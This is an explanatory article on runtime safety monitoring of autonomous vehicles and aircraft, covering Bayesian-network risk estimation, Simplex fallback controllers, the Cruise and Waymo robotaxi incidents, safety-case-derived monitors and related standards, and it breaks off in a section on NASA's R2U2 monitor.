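# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems and the estimation of risk with Bayesian networks

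## Runtime monitors, risk and Bayesian networks

A runtime monitor observes a system in operation and reports whether a stated condition holds, or how likely it is to hold. On an autonomous vehicle, aircraft, ship or robot, the report can trigger a fallback action such as slowing, stopping or, for an underwater vehicle, surfacing. The simplest monitors compare one measurement with a fixed bound. Others estimate the probability of an accident from several uncertain observations, such as fog ahead and a possible camera fault. They often use a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others.

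Runtime monitoring is older than the terms for it. Computers have long had watchdog timers, which restart a machine that stops responding, but "runtime verification" became the name of a research workshop only in 2001. Control engineers use the term "runtime assurance" when the monitor can also override the system's commands.

### Hazard, mishap and risk

A mishap, in the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), is an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. A car going too fast to stop within the distance its sensors cover is in a hazardous state; if the road happens to be empty, no mishap follows. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. (The current version of the standard is a revision of September 2023, as the catalogue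 entry GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) shows.)

The standard combines severity and probability in a table. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, which covers any death or a loss of at least 10 million dollars. Probability runs from frequent down to improbable, generally less than one in a million, with a separate level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A catastrophic mishap is a high risk if it is occasional, a serious risk if it is remote and a medium risk if it is improbable. Research systems often multiply the two instead. For example, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, define risk as likelihood times severity. Many monitors compute only the probability of a collision, which has to be combined with the collision's severity to give a risk.

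An influence factor is a condition of the system or its surroundings that changes the likelihood of a mishap. Papers on shipping use the term "risk influencing factor". *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) divides these factors into external ones, in the surroundings, and internal ones, such as a failed component or a sensor with too short a range. An influence factor does not have to be dangerous in itself. For example, fog over an empty test track harms nobody, but it makes a camera more likely to miss something.

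### Why checks before deployment fall short

Before a conventional machine goes into service, its makers list the hazards, test the design and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers an operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, traffic and speed for which they designed the machine. A car in city traffic meets more combinations of these conditions than anyone can list, and the consequences of a fault depend on the combination. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) gives the example of an airbag. If it inflates without cause while a person is driving, it both shocks and distracts the driver, but in autonomous mode only the shock matters. A failure to inflate matters only in a collision.

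Designers who cannot know the actual conditions have to assume bad ones. Schneider and colleagues, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, point out that a machine built for the worst case stops in situations where it could safely have carried on. Overcautious driving also doesn't necessarily make a road safer, since human drivers often break the fixed distance rules that an automated car would keep. Once the machine is running, it can measure many of the conditions its designers did not know.

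Learned components are a further difficulty because their behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and Schneider and colleagues see no adequate way to analyse a trained network instead. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) attribute many failures to differences between the training data and the data the component receives in use. An out-of-distribution detector is a monitor that flags such unfamiliar inputs. Performance also varies on familiar inputs. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) note that a camera-based system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather, so a single average failure rate can seriously understate the risk in bad conditions.

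Longer testing is a poor remedy because the events that matter most are rare. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying. This assumes that failures occur at a constant rate λ, so the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Herd and colleagues likewise call mileage tests impractical for rare catastrophic events on the road.

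*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the evidence also becomes outdated as developers update the models, surroundings change and incoming data drift away from what the developers assumed. A certificate based on a snapshot from before deployment therefore suits such a system badly. The earlier checks are still needed, however. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance adds confidence but does not excuse designers from having some confidence in the system it protects.

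### The monitoring loop

In each cycle, a monitor collects new observations, turns them into an assessment and compares the assessment with a limit. If the assessment exceeds the limit, the monitor triggers a fallback action. Schneider and colleagues describe the cycle as monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with each step using models that engineers prepare beforehand.

Hartsell and colleagues describe the current state using three sets of data: the faults now present, the conditions of the environment, and the outputs of other monitors, such as an out-of-distribution detector. The assessment has to combine these because a fault matters more in some places than in others. For example, a car with a failed rear sensor may be fit to continue along a motorway but not to reverse out of a driveway.

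People set the limit, usually long before the journey, and so decide how much risk is acceptable. The fallback can also be graded. Arshadizadeh and colleagues simulate a platoon of automated lorries or cars, in which each vehicle follows the one ahead at a short distance. The system has six states, which range from normal operation through cautious driving and deceleration to hard braking. In one state, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control because the sign recogniser is no longer trustworthy.

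Timing decides whether any of this helps. Hartsell and colleagues put the deadlines of real-time systems at tens of milliseconds, and an alarm is useless if it comes when no safe action remains. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore asks engineers to write down, for each condition they monitor:

- the assumption at stake;
- the signal that tests it and how often the signal arrives;
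- the threshold;
- the required response and its deadline;
- who has authority to confirm or resolve the event.

The same work recommends watching for slow decline, such as increasingly frequent replanning, which can reveal a shrinking margin before any single event counts as a failure. It also recognizes that the monitor itself can fail through stale data, a wrong threshold, gaps in coverage, or so many alerts that operators start to ignore them.

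### Handing control to a simpler controller

In a runtime assurance architecture, a primary controller proposes each command. A checking mechanism passes safe commands through unchanged. If a command is unsafe, the mechanism modifies it or substitutes one from a backup controller.

The primary controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, installed less than two years earlier, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

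The best-known general form of runtime monitoring is the Simplex architecture. It pairs a high-performance controller, which may contain neural networks, with a high-assurance controller built from well-understood methods, and a decision module switches between them. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a related scheme in the Boeing 777, where a complex controller flies the aircraft and a secondary one, built on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The Simplex architecture is attractive because its safety argument depends on verifying the backup and the switch, which are both fairly simple. Hobbs and colleagues observe that engineers can then change the primary controller without repeating that verification.

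The hard part is knowing when to switch to the backup controller. Suppose a car must stay more than 5 m from a parked lorry. It is travelling at a speed v of 20 m/s and can brake at a rate a of up to 5 m/s², so it needs at least v²/2a = 40 m to stop. At 42 m from the lorry the car still obeys the rule, but it will break the rule even with full braking, which would stop it only 2 m away. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that obey the rule now, from the safe set, the states from which the controller can keep obeying it indefinitely. For this car the safe set requires v² < 2a(d − 5), where d is the distance to the lorry in metres, so at 20 m/s the backup must take over while the car is still more than 45 m away.

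Engineers can compute the safe set in advance, or the vehicle can simulate its backup manoeuvre a few seconds ahead and check that it ends safely. Computing the set in advance makes the check quick but becomes intractable for complicated machines. Simulation handles changing surroundings better but loses accuracy the further ahead it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a common compromise, a fixed ellipsoid inside the region from which the backup can recover. Checking the ellipsoid takes little computation, but it is overcautious for nonlinear systems. The system also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a specified release condition holds, while an unlatched one returns control as soon as the system re-enters the safe set.

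All of this depends on the decision module having accurate information about its surroundings. The switch cannot protect against hitting a pedestrian whom a learned detector has missed, because the pedestrian does not appear in the data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, where learned and safety components cooperate. Another approach is to estimate how likely the detector is to miss something under current conditions.

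### Checking a property and estimating a probability

A property check determines whether measurements meet a condition, such as a distance of more than 5 m to the next obstacle. Properties can also concern the order of events over time, which engineers express in a notation called temporal logic. A probability estimate gives the likelihood of an event, such as a collision in the next minute. It has to specify a period or an occasion, since a collision is more likely within an hour than within a minute. It also requires a model that connects current sensor readings with what may happen later.

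Engineers can write a property check in a few lines, test it thoroughly and explain it to an accident investigator. But a distance check ignores possible error in the reading, and one with a 5 m limit gives opposite results for 5.1 m and 4.9 m. Separate checks can also miss combined effects, such as when light fog and a slightly dirty lens each pass but together leave the camera nearly blind. According to Herd and colleagues, most runtime monitoring still reports only "violated" or "not violated", without a probability of failure. Schneider and colleagues find physical measures such as time to collision insufficient on their own because they leave out how road users react to one another. They recommend models that imitate human reasoning about risk, including Bayesian networks.

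A probability estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing. A tape measure can reveal a bad distance reading at once, but a single trip cannot show whether an estimate of 2% is right. Many trips are needed to check its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

A monitor can combine property checks with risk estimates. Once engineers set a limit, the monitor can check a property such as "the estimated probability is below 1%". Schneider and colleagues allow for risk estimates from machine learning in the outer layers of protection, with a simple conventional mechanism as the last layer. This division makes sense because an estimate that rises early can prompt a gentle reduction in speed, and a simple distance check can still apply the emergency brake if the estimate was wrong.

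### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network consists of a directed graph without cycles and a set of conditional probabilities. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity. An arrow from "fog" to "missed obstacle" makes fog a parent of missed obstacle, so the probability of a miss depends directly on whether there is fog. When the quantities have a few separate states, each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents needs only the unconditional probability of each of its states.

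The graph matters for what it leaves out. For any list of quantities, the rules of probability allow the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of states, to be a product in which each quantity depends on all those before it. *Context-Specific Approximation in Probabilistic Inference* (2013), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work of 1988, shows how the network shortens the product: each quantity keeps its parents and drops the other predecessors. The result is

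$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

In an equivalent definition from *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), each quantity is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. A quantity's descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following the arrows. A network can require far fewer numbers than the full joint table. In an example from *Inference in Graded Bayesian Networks* (2019) with 24 yes-or-no quantities, the table has 16,777,216 entries and the network needs 95 numbers.

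Inference means computing the probability of one quantity given what the monitor has observed about others. The computer multiplies the relevant table entries, adds up the products over all states of the unobserved quantities and divides by the probability of the observations. This can be quick in a sparse network, but in a dense one the work can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. The numbers in the tables come from experiments, simulation, records or expert judgement, and obtaining them is often harder than the arithmetic. Herd and colleagues doubt that engineers can build and maintain a single network for an entire vehicle.

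### A worked example: fog and a camera fault

In this example, a vehicle relies on a camera to detect obstacles. The network has four yes-or-no nodes: fog, camera fault, missed obstacle and mishap. Fog and camera fault have no parents, and both are parents of missed obstacle, which is the only parent of mishap. The toy network in *Bayesian network approach to building an affective module* (2025), a paper on modelling drivers, has the same structure. All the numbers below are invented, and every probability is for one encounter with an obstacle.

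Fog is present with probability 0.1 and a camera fault with probability 0.02, independently. A mishap occurs with probability 0.2 if the camera misses the obstacle and 0.001 if it detects the obstacle. The remaining table gives the probability of a miss in each of the four combinations of fog and camera fault. The last column is this probability multiplied by the probability of the combination.

| Fog | Camera fault | Probability of situation | Probability of a miss in it | Product |
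|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 | 0.01 | 0.00882 |
| yes | no | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 | 0.10 | 0.00980 |
| no | yes | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.30 | 0.00540 |
| yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.00100 |

The products add up to 0.02502, so before any observation the vehicle misses about 2.5% of obstacles. The probability of a mishap is 0.02502 × 0.2 + 0.97498 × 0.001 = 0.00598, or about 0.6%.

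Now the vehicle observes fog. Only the foggy situations remain possible, and the probability of a miss becomes 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.108. The probability of a mishap is then 0.108 × 0.2 + 0.892 × 0.001 = 0.0225, a little over 2.2%. With a limit of 1% per encounter, the monitor leaves the speed alone before the observation and orders the vehicle to slow down after it. The same calculation covers other observations:

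| What the monitor has observed | Probability of a mishap | Decision at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6% | keep speed |
| no fog | 0.4% | keep speed |
| fog | 2.2% | slow down |
| camera fault, fog unknown | 6.5% | slow down |
| fog and camera fault | 10% | slow down or stop |

A design review that looked only at the average of 0.6% would have passed this vehicle, although one encounter in ten takes place in fog, where the likelihood of a mishap is more than twice the limit. If slowing down changes only the chance that a missed obstacle leads to a mishap, it must cut that chance from 20% to about 8% to bring the total likelihood of a mishap in fog down to 1%. If no practical speed achieves this, the vehicle should stop. Because the 1% limit doesn't account for severity, engineers would want a far lower one where the obstacle may be a child than where it can only be a cardboard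 box.

The network can also infer causes from effects, against the direction of its arrows. Suppose radar detects an obstacle that the camera missed. The probability of a camera fault rises from 2% to 0.0064/0.02502, or about 26%. If the vehicle then detects fog, the probability drops to about 9%, because fog also explains the miss. A monitor can use these probabilities to decide whether to attribute the miss to a camera fault or to the weather.

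The results depend on the arrows as much as on the probabilities. If damp air also causes camera faults, the graph needs an arrow from fog to camera fault. If the probability of a camera fault in fog is then 0.1 instead of 0.02, the probability of a mishap in fog rises from 2.2% to 2.9%.

### Networks that extend over time

The example treats each encounter separately, but a camera that has failed usually stays failed. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the nodes at successive time steps and adds arrows from one step to the next. *Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Large-Scale Dynamic Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2023) describes such a network as an initial model for the starting step and a transition model that the computer applies repeatedly to link each step to the next. Engineers can write both models by hand or learn them from recorded data. The network can then combine weak evidence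 from successive steps. For the same vehicle in clear weather, if a fault is either present throughout or absent throughout, one missed obstacle raises the probability of a camera fault from 2% to 38%, and a second miss at the next encounter raises it to 95%.

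## Deciding what a driverless car must monitor

A Bayesian network can combine weak evidence over several seconds, but only the evidence its designers chose to feed into it. Two failures of driverless taxis show how that choice can go wrong: a collision involving the American company Cruise in 2023, and a series of wrong turns into closed freeway lanes by its competitor Waymo in 2026. The investigations do not describe a Bayesian risk monitor in either company's cars. In both cases, an assumption made before deployment turned out to be false on the road, and no onboard system reported this in time.

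### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

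Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission, the technical one with redactions. Koopman (2024) combines their separate timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, which makes them easier to follow. Times in the table count from the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

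| Time (seconds) | Event | Response of the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian point to a collision | None |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | None; it predicts that neither will enter its lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, with the car 6.55 m short of the point where it will hit her | None yet |
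| −0.25 | An unidentified object occupies the road ahead | Brakes and steers right |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Detects a collision but classifies it as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Rejects the spot as a place to stay |
| 1.83 | The car moves off | Starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The wheels have turned by different amounts | Enters a degraded mode and begins to stop |
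| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | |

The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her, so its sensors were not the problem up to that point. Its planning software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other or what a collision in the next lane could throw into the robotaxi's lane.

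Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have stopped the car in time. The car sent the command about half a second too late. Exponent still concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The conclusion about human drivers is plausible, since people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But 2.1 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the last moment for braking, which is harder to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion about the software. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the car could have stopped.

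### Why the fallback made things worse

After the impact, the software had to determine what kind of object the car had struck and where. It treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, so it made no difference that it had stopped recognising the pedestrian as one. The location did matter, and the software took it from her track just before contact. At that moment the lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car.

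Cruise's rules required the car to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact of this kind, and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject the spot, so the car moved to find another. If either the track or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed still.

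The manoeuvre rested on the assumption that getting out of traffic is safer than staying put. That is usually true after a scrape with another car, and robotaxis that blocked traffic and emergency crews had already strained Cruise's relations with the city. But the assumption is false when a person is under the car. The industry calls the result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. He argues that the car should at least have waited for a remote operator's approval. Instead, it set off again one-twentieth of a second after stopping, and it was already pulling over when remote staff in Arizona connected, within five seconds of the impact.

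Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The parts were working as designed, so a monitor of component health would have detected nothing wrong before the impact. But the car had other evidence. It had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, and one of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

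A much cruder check ended the manoeuvre. Her body resisted the car's motion, one wheel slipped, and the mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a mode meant for impaired driving ability. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check worked even though no component had identified a person under the car, but it took almost four seconds after the car moved off to trigger a stop.

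More test driving could easily have missed the flaw. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles. A fleet has a 61% chance of covering five million miles without such a collision if one occurs every 10 million miles on average, and a 95% chance if one occurs every 100 million. The company recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary in the same circumstances.

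People were also slow to put the evidence together. A remote operator saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, but the first company-wide message about the dragging did not go out until 3:45 the next morning. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had withheld information. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed officials ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in its meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had probably interfered in three of them and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic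 Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation in January 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives these dates and reports that the following week the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no injuries or collisions and also suspended freeway service in its other markets.

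Waymo had faced the same problem in the spring. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and in May seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. One passenger said the car sped up among construction signs and lights while police chased it. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 driving systems in June.

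NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to a failure to recognise construction zones, to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. These causes call for different monitors. If the software does not recognise a closure, it detects no problem and starts no fallback. An independent check for cones and signs might help there. If it recognises the closure but steers into it to avoid something else, better detection would not help, and the useful check compares the planned path with every known closure. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), citing the recall notice, reports that the cars in Phoenix failed to recognise that the ramps were closed.

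Freeway service depended on the assumption that a car would keep out of a closed lane or at least detect that it had entered one. On 16 June, Waymo began installing a software update that addressed both avoidance and detection, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall data. The cars were back on freeways by July.

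The company's decision to keep the whole fleet off freeways was the fallback that did work. It resembles a latched backup controller, which stays in charge until a release condition holds. Waymo resumed service after an update that did not prevent the November incidents, so the release condition was too weak. The DMV has now set a stricter one. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

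It is hard to tell from the counts whether the June update reduced the problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an article on a car enthusiasts' site, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. There were 13 in April and May. But Waymo had extended its Californian service area in August, and nobody can turn these counts into comparable rates without the number of freeway miles or, better, the number of closures the cars passed. Waymo's cars may well have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on average, as the company maintains, and still be unsafe around roadworks.

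It is similarly unclear whether an earlier repair worked. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under investigation came after the update. A company needs to monitor whether an update has fixed the problem instead of assuming that it has.

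On 19 November Waymo filed two further recalls. One, for closed lanes, had no finished remedy the next day. The other followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but then passing vehicles briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The software in effect dropped the instruction once the officer was out of view. Cruise's software had made a comparable error with a pedestrian who had just disappeared in front of the car. A dynamic Bayesian network could continue to treat a person who drops out of view as probably present, and an ordinary rule with a timer could have the same effect. Both designs require someone to identify the disappearance as a hazard first.

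### Deriving monitors from the safety case

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) use the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas engineers often monitor whatever data are available or choose monitors by judgement. A safety case written before deployment contains predictions about the machine and its surroundings, any of which may be wrong or become wrong later. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy identify each prediction and work out how someone could detect that it was wrong.

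Engineers start with a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format that shows the case as a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. For each element that operation could undermine, they write a challenge, which is a statement that would defeat the element if it were true. They also name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge. These challenges are hypothetical before deployment. For each piece of counter-evidence, the engineers then specify what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger, which is the point at which they treat the challenge as real.

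The worked example is an object detector on a driverless car, with a safety requirement that it must meet. The safety case supports this in two ways. Test results show that the detector meets the requirement, provided that the test cases cover the operating conditions and the test platform resembles the real car. The way engineers designed and developed the detector gives further confidence. Four of the challenges are:

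| Challenge | What to monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse on the road than the requirement allows | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in the test results |
| The cars meet conditions that the developers did not predict | Camera images from inside the operational design domain | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar features | Images outside the distribution of the test images |
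| Someone has changed the vehicle since deployment | Physical changes, such as new sensors or processors | Whether the change may affect the software's performance | Notice of a modification |
| Someone has changed the detector since deployment | Software version | Whether the detector's software has changed | An unapproved version is running |

The full example has nine items, including a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration and a lidar that stops supplying data. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count maintenance records and incident reports as monitors, so many of their triggers start a human review. The car itself must respond to a lost lidar signal within moments, while a rising rate of missed pedestrians may take weeks to show.

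The 10% margin depends on how much better the detector did in tests than required. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the requirement allows 10 misses per 1,000 miles and the tests found 5. The trigger is then 5.5. If a fleet has 6 misses per 1,000 miles, the test results no longer describe it accurately, but it still meets the requirement, so engineers have time to find out why the rate differs.

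Such a trigger also needs data from enough miles. If the true rate is still 5 per 1,000 miles and misses occur independently, 1,000 miles of driving will include 6 or more misses about 38% of the time. Over 100,000 miles, the chance of a false alarm falls to roughly 1%. Misses are also hard to count, because a detector does not report the pedestrians it misses. The operator has to find them another way, such as with a second sensor, later images in which the pedestrian becomes visible, or human review of recordings.

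When a trigger fires, the operator works out which claims it affects. A rise in missed pedestrians may point to a weak detector, unfamiliar streets or a badly chosen trigger, and may concern the whole fleet or only the cars in one region. The operator then either documents a rebuttal, such as evidence that another sensor makes up for the misses, or acts. It can lower the speed limit, ban the cars from certain places or, at the extreme, ground the fleet. Someone has to be responsible for this process, but the necessary information may be spread among the manufacturer, fleet owners, garages and private owners. At Cruise, contractors were the first to see signs that a car had dragged a pedestrian.

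Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose to automate part of this work. In their scheme, a label links each monitor to a claim in the diagram. If a monitored assumption fails or a numerical confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim for review. They have applied the pre-deployment stage to an illustrative scenario in which a robot inspects a nuclear store, but the runtime stage is still a proposal. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy likewise offer a simplified example and leave it to later studies to determine whether their monitors work in service.

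### One assumption from the Cruise collision

The method can be tried on the assumption behind Cruise's pull-over. The example below is hypothetical and uses invented limits, and neither Cruise nor Hawkins and Ryan Conmy produced it.

- **Claim:** after a collision, the car moves only when nobody is underneath it or directly in its way.
- **Challenge:** the software does not know where the person it struck is.
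- **Counter-evidence:** a person was close to the car shortly before the collision and the software has since lost track of them.
- **Criterion:** the number of people whom the car tracked within 5 m during the last five seconds and cannot locate now.
- **Trigger:** one such person after any detected collision.
- **Response:** the car stays still until a remote operator has looked at the camera images and released it.

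In the San Francisco collision, the software last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before contact, and the car first stopped 1.78 seconds after contact. The trigger would have fired before the car could move again. It would not have depended on the map or on whether the software classified the impact as frontal or lateral.

After a minor bump on a busy street, the rule would also keep the car stopped if a pedestrian had walked behind a parked van, and the car might then block an ambulance. This should happen rarely because the rule applies only after a collision, and a remote operator who answers within seconds can keep the delay short. A poor connection would lengthen the delay, so it should be recorded as a further challenge, with a monitor on the link.

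A second monitor could count, across the fleet, how often the software gets the impact location wrong in harmless bumps. Staff could find these errors by comparing the software's classification with video after every collision. The errors should be more common than cases of people being dragged. Counting those cases would be useless because the first is already a disaster, and Cruise's own estimate puts such collisions many millions of miles apart. Near misses would provide even more data. In its investigation, NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, of which five were collisions.

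### Challenges that nobody thinks of

The method works only if somebody thinks of the right challenge. Going through the safety case claim by claim makes oversights less likely, but reviewers may dismiss the right question as far-fetched. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who, even after the collision, called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A reviewer who had raised it a year earlier might have received the same answer. The safety case may also omit an assumption, such as the need for clear space beneath the car during a pull-over, which leaves reviewers with no claim to challenge.

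Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its surroundings, which allow stricter checks on whether a set of safety requirements is complete. They accept that some uncertainty will remain because the surroundings are so complex. A partial remedy is to add monitors that do not depend on a particular scenario, such as the wheel-rotation check at Cruise. Unexplained resistance to motion is a reason to stop whatever the cause, and engineers can specify a check for it without having imagined a trapped pedestrian.

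### What standards and rules ask for

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first issued in 2020, calls for a safety case and safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, the rate of missed pedestrians would be such an indicator, with the 10% margin as its threshold. The standard leaves the choice of indicators and thresholds largely to the developer, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method is meant to guide that choice.

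In aviation, ASTM F3269 covers the runtime-assurance architecture. ASTM International first published the standard in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it to other aircraft systems in 2021. It concerns a response within a single flight, whereas a safety performance indicator can build up over a fleet's lifetime. A company could meet either standard without having the kind of monitor the other requires.

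The March 2024 version of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning deals with the learned component itself. Applicants must define the component's operational design domain, monitor whether its inputs stay within that domain, monitor its outputs, and collect in-service data for continuing safety assessment. The input check corresponds to the challenge about unfamiliar camera images in the table, but it would help less with an error like Cruise's, where a wrong impact location led to the wrong manoeuvre. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

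California revised its binding rules for driverless vehicles in 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the rules require companies to report more data and set standards for remote staff. They also provide for emergency zones that driverless vehicles must stay out of, or leave if already inside, and violations can lead to suspension of the permit. A car's cameras cannot detect a boundary that exists only in an official order. To comply, the car must receive the order and its software must act on it, so the age of the car's last update on these zones is another thing to monitor.

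## Unmanned aircraft: combining logical checks with fault diagnosis

Once engineers have decided what to monitor, they have to express each check precisely enough for a computer and decide what to conclude when one fails. R2U2, a monitor that began as a collaboration at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013, uses temporal logic formulas to check the order and timing of events, and a Bayesian network to estimate which component has failed.

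The name is short for "Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit". Being unobtrusive matters in aviation because a change to certified flight software can mean certifying it again. Schumann, Rozier and colleagues therefore put the monitor on a separate programmable chip, which reads the aircraft's data over a one-way link (*Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, 2015). They designed it for NASA's Swift, an electric experimental aircraft with a 13-metre wingspan. The one-way link protects the flight computer, but it also means that this version can only diagnose a fault, not trigger a fallback action.

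### A flight rule as a formula

Metric temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always" (□) requires a condition to hold at every moment, and "eventually" (◇) requires it to hold at least once, within whatever bounds the engineer attaches. The rule that altitude must rise within 10 seconds of a climb command becomes

$$\Box\,(\text{climb command} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,10]}\ \text{altitude rising}).$$

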